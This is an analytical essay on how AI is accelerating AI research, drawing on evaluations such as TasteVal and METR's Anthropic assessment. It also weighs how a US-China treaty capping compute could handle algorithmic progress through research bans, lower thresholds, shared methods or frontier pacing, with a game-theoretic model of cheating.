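Besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments are worth the compute, a skill that would matter more if chips were scarce. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill with eight new problems, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two of 24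 recruited human experts also attempted each problem under the same limits, and the best human attempt was used for comparison.

The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The compute advantage of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the trend continued, a state whose AI was four months behind would need about 2.5 times the computing time to get the same experimental result.

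The quality of the results shows less sign of acceleration. The best models' final scores have doubled about every 15 months throughout. Models have become much faster at reaching an expert's result, but their progress beyond it has not sped up. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick, easily checked results, so the models may have less of an advantage on research that takes months to evaluate.

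### Whether progress has sped up

The most detailed evidence about a leading company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

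Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave accelerations from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4-fold. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Better models come partly from larger training runs, which AI research doesn't speed up, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't grow faster, research labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough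 estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve times.

Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) disputes how much AI contributed to this acceleration. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more compute. After Tadepalli accounts for the added compute, AI explains less than half of the acceleration. This matters for a freeze, which would stop research compute from growing. In his model, the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI made labour ten times as productive and research compute stayed the same, software would improve 3.5 times as fast. If research compute also tripled, software would improve 5.8 times as fast.

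Public data don't clearly show an acceleration. According to IFP, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking had found no recent speedup as of August, although Anthropic's own tests showed its models on a new, faster trend. This may be partly because Epoch tests released models. Mowshowitz points out that the results for Anthropic's released models could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

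A rival state that distils a leader's public models is copying older models than the ones the leader now uses for research. IFP warns that automation could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells.

### A decisive lead or a gradual one

Rhodium Group wrote in December that the central question for US technology controls is whether full recursive self-improvement would give the leading country a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. It places Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls on one side. They argue that the US has limited time to use its lead in compute, and that it can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too. Rhodium places Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and others on the other side. They see AI research by AI as one more step in normal development, and argue that tighter controls would push China towards making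 its own chips.

Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips. They also disagree about more than the speed of research. Even if the effects are gradual, as Huang's side expects, a gap could still widen steadily under a long treaty if ideas stopped crossing the border. If China could steal each new model, the lead would be short even if progress accelerated sharply, as Anthropic's side predicts.

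A decisive lead under a cap therefore requires that progress accelerate and that the follower's lag not shrink in proportion. If returns are only slightly above 1, as in Tadepalli's central estimate, acceleration alone won't produce such a lead within a couple of years. IFP adds that full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate, which hiring and chip purchases have sustained so far. Under a freeze, automated researchers might only make up for the missing chips, so progress would not accelerate even though AI was improving AI.

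Cotra takes the opposite possibility seriously. In her simple extrapolation, each speedup helps produce the next, and AI reaches superintelligence within a year. If that happened under a cap, a seven-month lag could cover most of the period that mattered. The follower might later acquire the same methods, but the leader would have had months to use far more capable AI in cyber operations or weapons design.

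### How automation helps followers

The follower can also use AI to do research. Since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, any state with enough chips can download one and use it for this. The follower can also use AI to reconstruct a rival's methods. An AI system could read every new paper, query the rival's products for clues, code dozens of possible explanations and test them in small training runs. DeepSeek's researchers did similar work, mostly by hand, to match OpenAI's o1 in four months.

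TasteVal gives some reason to think that AI will be especially good at catching up. The follower knows roughly what result it is trying to reach and can check whether it has succeeded, while the leader has to find something better without knowing whether it exists. In the experiments, AI's speed at matching a known result increased much more quickly than its ability to improve on one. The experiments didn't involve copying a rival's secret, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that automation could shorten the follower's lag as well as speed up progress at the frontier.

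Epoch AI argues that an efficiency gain changes the competition only if it helps developers with little compute much more than those with a lot. Giving both states the same AI researcher doesn't meet this condition, because the state with more chips will run more copies. AI that is mainly good at reconstructing methods does meet it, because the leader has less to copy. Epoch also points out that catching up makes it easier to move ahead later. A follower that caught up would be running the same AI research loop from the same starting point, and with equal hardware either side could make the next advance.

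But AI can speed up only part of the copying. Suppose a follower lags by seven months, with three spent waiting for useful information and four spent on reconstruction. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the leader's algorithms are 1.9 times as efficient as the follower's. If AI then doubles the leader's rate of progress and halves the reconstruction time, the lag falls to five months, but the leader's algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient. Even if reconstruction were instant, the three-month wait would leave them 1.7 times as efficient, or 3 times if the leader progressed at four times its original rate.

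How long the follower waits depends on people, spies and product releases, which don't speed up just because research does. A leader can also make the wait longer. Anthropic told METR that it had removed evidence from the report to avoid helping other AI developers. In future, the most useful secrets might be in the records of experiments run by AI, which a company could keep on its own computers and show to few employees. One of the main ways methods now spread is through researchers changing jobs and talking socially. Automation could close that route, which would make stealing the records or the weights matter more.

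### Observations that would decide it

Better data on efficiency would help most in determining how fast the loop can run. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates without more chips. His conditions for acceleration held in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. A company could track each month how much compute it needs to run a model that reaches a fixed score, and compare this with its research effort. Leading companies presumably have these figures but don't publish them.

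Such data would be more useful if the company also kept its research compute constant for several months, though no ordinary competitor has a reason to do this. If progress continued to accelerate, that would count against the view that a hardware cap would restrain algorithmic progress. If it fell back to the old pace, Tadepalli would be right that the extra chips had caused much of the acceleration.

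If TasteVal's final scores began doubling every few months, as the savings in compute have, AI would be pushing research beyond what experts can do, and the leader would gain more from AI than it does now. If only the savings kept growing, followers might gain about as much as the leader.

The most direct evidence on parity would be how the lag changes as the leader speeds up. If American progress has doubled in pace, Chinese developers must halve their lag to keep the gap in effective compute from growing. In November the lag was still estimated at six to nine months, about the average since 2023, which suggests that they haven't yet halved it. This evidence is weak because the estimates mostly cover released models, and because differences in chips and the recent crackdown on distillation also affect the lag. A better test would compare the two countries' best internal models every few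 months, which neither government can do today.

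## What a treaty could do about algorithmic progress

To address algorithmic progress as well as compute, a treaty could restrict the research itself, lower the compute cap as methods improve, have the two states share what they find, or let their methods diverge and slow the most advanced developers. People who expect private leads to last have the most reason to want research restricted or shared. If ideas leak quickly anyway, slowing the most advanced developers may be enough, and if the cap itself slows research, the treaty might need little else.

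### Stopping the research

The most complete draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It aims to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than people until it is safe to do so, possibly for decades. Parity between the United States and China would be a by-product.

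The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored data centre. People could keep using existing models. The United States and China would run the agreement through a joint council, and each could check the other's compliance for itself.

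Scher and colleagues added limits on research because better methods would otherwise keep raising capabilities. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to be equally sure that nobody is building something dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Another jump like that might come with little warning.

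The limits would cover research that makes general AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. Work on narrow uses, such as self-driving cars, could continue. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, encouraging whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods from before the agreement, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

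This last rule would directly affect private leads. A company with a secret method from before the agreement would presumably have to show it to inspectors before using it in a monitored run.

The main objection is that nobody can easily prove research has stopped. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI points out that a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research programmes. Even a state with no such programme would have to convince its rival that it had none. Researchers could also move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Barnett thinks other governments might notice if a state recruited top researchers into a secret project, but he thinks restrictions on people would work far less well once AI can do the research.

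Early research also leaves little physical trace. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and at the speed MIRI assumes, a cluster of that size could do that much computing in about 40 minutes. A state could therefore look for new methods on unmonitored chips, though it would struggle to test them in large runs.

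### Lowering the ceiling

If research continued, a fixed ceiling on training compute would allow more capable models every year, and negotiators could respond by lowering the ceiling. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how its researchers chose a threshold of 10^24 FLOP and why they made it adjustable.

MIRI's researchers would have preferred to limit capabilities directly. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain, whereas they can estimate its training compute before they start. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, so MIRI set the limit, 10^24 operations, well below the frontier. The researchers also expected the agreement to take a year or two to come into force, by which time the same amount of compute would train a better model.

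Other considerations favour a higher limit. Inspectors could more easily notice a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips than one of 10^24 on 1,000. A very low limit would also restrict hobbyists and computing unrelated to AI.

To hold capability constant at what 10^24 operations can achieve when the treaty begins, governments would have to lower the ceiling as algorithms improved. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, the ceiling would have to reach 10^22 in a little over four years. If it fell 60-fold a year, the ceiling would have to reach that level in about 13 months. At 10^22, the ban would start at the size of run that the draft originally left unmonitored.

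Each reduction would also require the two governments to agree on how much methods had improved, which would be harder than comparing cruisers. A state with better methods than its rival realized would have a reason not to disclose them. A lower common ceiling wouldn't restore parity either. A state whose methods were four times as efficient as its rival's would keep that advantage if both could train with only a tenth of the compute.

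### When small clusters are enough

Barnett argues that continued progress would eventually make a compute cap unworkable for everyone, regardless of how the two largest powers compared. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, people will be able to train one on clusters too small for governments to monitor. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train such a model.

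MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. A model that needs 10^26 today would therefore take them 200 years. The time until the same cluster could train an equally capable model within a year depends on how fast the compute requirement falls:

- at 1.6-fold a year, the pace of the NanoGPT speedrun without data improvements, about 11 years;
- at 3-fold, just under 5 years;
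- at 60-fold, about 16 months.

The last two rates are the ends of the range Barnett cites, and progress under a treaty could be slower than either. But even at the slowest of these rates, the deadline falls within the decades MIRI has in mind.

Barnett also warns that better methods of distributed training, which spreads one run across separate sites, might let someone train a dangerous model on many permitted clusters. Governments could limit the memory in each cluster or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent developer might evade both. He classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Inspectors can close a loophole in chip monitoring after developers find it, but nobody can withdraw a training method once it has been published.

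At that point, the balance between Washington and Beijing is no longer the main problem. Scher and colleagues expected that if the two stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with today's frontier in a couple of years. Both rivals would then want to keep methods away from everyone else, including methods that one of them wants from the other.

### Sharing methods

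A treaty could also require each government to share every algorithmic advance with the other. With equal hardware, neither would have a private advantage. If one side had nine times as much hardware, its lead would stay at nine to one, or widen if the new methods worked best in large training runs.

Sharing would also make methods improve faster, so small clusters would be enough sooner. If each state working alone triples its efficiency every year, and half of its gains duplicate the other's, then each has a gain of √3, or 1.73-fold, that only it has found, and they have another 1.73-fold gain in common. By sharing, both would improve 1.73 × 1.73 × 1.73, or 5.2-fold, a year. After a little over three years of progress, instead of almost five, the 16 H100s could match today's 10^26-operation model with a training run of a year or less. More people would also know each method, so more could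 leak it to a third country.

A government would struggle to tell whether its rival had shared all its methods. A state could share dozens of small improvements and withhold a rare large one. Its rival might become suspicious if the state's models did better than the shared methods could explain, but it would need to be able to test the state's best models.

More modestly, *The Closing Window* recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what their internal models can do. These disclosures wouldn't speed up research much, although a government that learned what was possible would know what to look for. They would show both sides whether a gap was opening, and leave them to decide how to respond.

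### Slowing the frontier

Amodei accepts that methods will keep improving and proposes ways to limit how fast the most capable systems advance. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei says this pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach a verifiable understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. In November, Amodei outlined principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

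For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

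The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait for each generation hardly slows anything. He had compared Amodei's first essay to suggesting that someone driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon slow to 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that it would take six more generations of Claude to get from the start of runaway self-improvement to a critical level of capability, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

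The legal version would delay progress much more. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The actual delay would be shorter, because the company could continue its research during each wait with people and the previous model. If a company finished a new model every four months, it could use its newest model for research 88% of the time with a 14-day wait and 25% of the time with a 90-day wait.

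For parity, the attraction is that slower progress makes any given lag less important, and neither side has to reveal its methods.

The main objection is that this works only if both sides slow down. A year of delay would erase the American lead if Chinese companies kept going. To verify a mutual speed limit, evaluators would need to know what each country's newest models were doing inside its companies. China would have to give outside evaluators access to its developers, and both governments would worry that the evaluators were learning their developers' methods.

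### Would breaking the deal pay?

Each of these remedies could fail because of the commitment problem, if a state could gain so much from better methods that it would no longer want to keep its promise. Whether a state could gain that much depends on how quickly methods improve, how long its rival takes to notice and respond, and how damaging a confrontation would be.

Suppose two states have equal hardware and have agreed to stop improving their methods. Keeping the deal is worth 50 to each. If one of them forces a confrontation, the winner gets 100 and each side loses 10. A state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effective compute.

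One state secretly continues its research and triples its efficiency each year. The other takes six months to find out and catch up, which gives the cheating state 3^0.5, or 1.73, times its rival's effective compute and a 63% chance of winning a confrontation. If each side loses 10 in a confrontation, it is worth 63 − 10 = 53 to the cheating state, compared with 50 from the deal, so the state gains by cheating. If each side loses 20, a confrontation is worth 43, and the state does better by keeping the deal.

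The table gives the number of months a state would have to detect cheating and catch up before breaking the deal became worthwhile.

| Cost of a confrontation to each side | 1.6-fold progress a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 22 | 9 | 4 |
| 30 | 35 | 15 | 7 |

The payoffs are invented, but they show that making a confrontation more damaging can strengthen a treaty as much as better inspections can. A confrontation between two nuclear-armed states could do far more damage than any in the table. The treaty is also safest if progress under a cap falls to the pace of the small-scale contests.

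The same figures apply to a treaty that limits only hardware, if one side makes all the discoveries and the other copies them after a fixed lag. The leader then gains the advantage without breaking the treaty, by keeping its methods secret.

A state that openly withdrew from the treaty could act quickly if it still had its chips, a weakness Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their draft. Under the draft, a state could expel the inspectors and restart large training runs. A site the size of Colossus 2 could complete a run 100 times the draft's limit within days, and any method the state had developed in secret would multiply what it got from that run. Scher and colleagues write that if governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild.

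### What China would accept

None of these remedies changes the hardware ratio, and if research stops or both sides share everything, China can no longer use better methods to make up for having fewer chips. Under a cap that froze the present ratio, China might therefore prefer to leave research unrestricted, even if American researchers were likely to benefit too.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in October that China won't accept permanent second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development and to trade that threat for a mutual deal. The threat could work by making life without a deal worse for China, but only if China needs something the United States can withhold. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying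 to build its own. He also thought China's chips were probably many years behind, which would leave Washington some leverage for now. A threat alone wouldn't change who was in second place. For that, the United States would have to offer a different hardware ratio or a way for China to catch up.

The two governments have agreed to much less than any of these proposals. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the outcomes of Xi's visit to Washington in September, including an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House used almost the same words but called AI "super intelligence". Neither text limits research or training, or requires either side to share algorithms.

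Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests might help the two countries agree on how far apart their models were, but only for models they were willing to test and discuss. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

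EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements about the incident channel didn't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel is also meant to warn of serious incidents involving AI models, so a government that had quietly made its training four times as efficient would have nothing to report.
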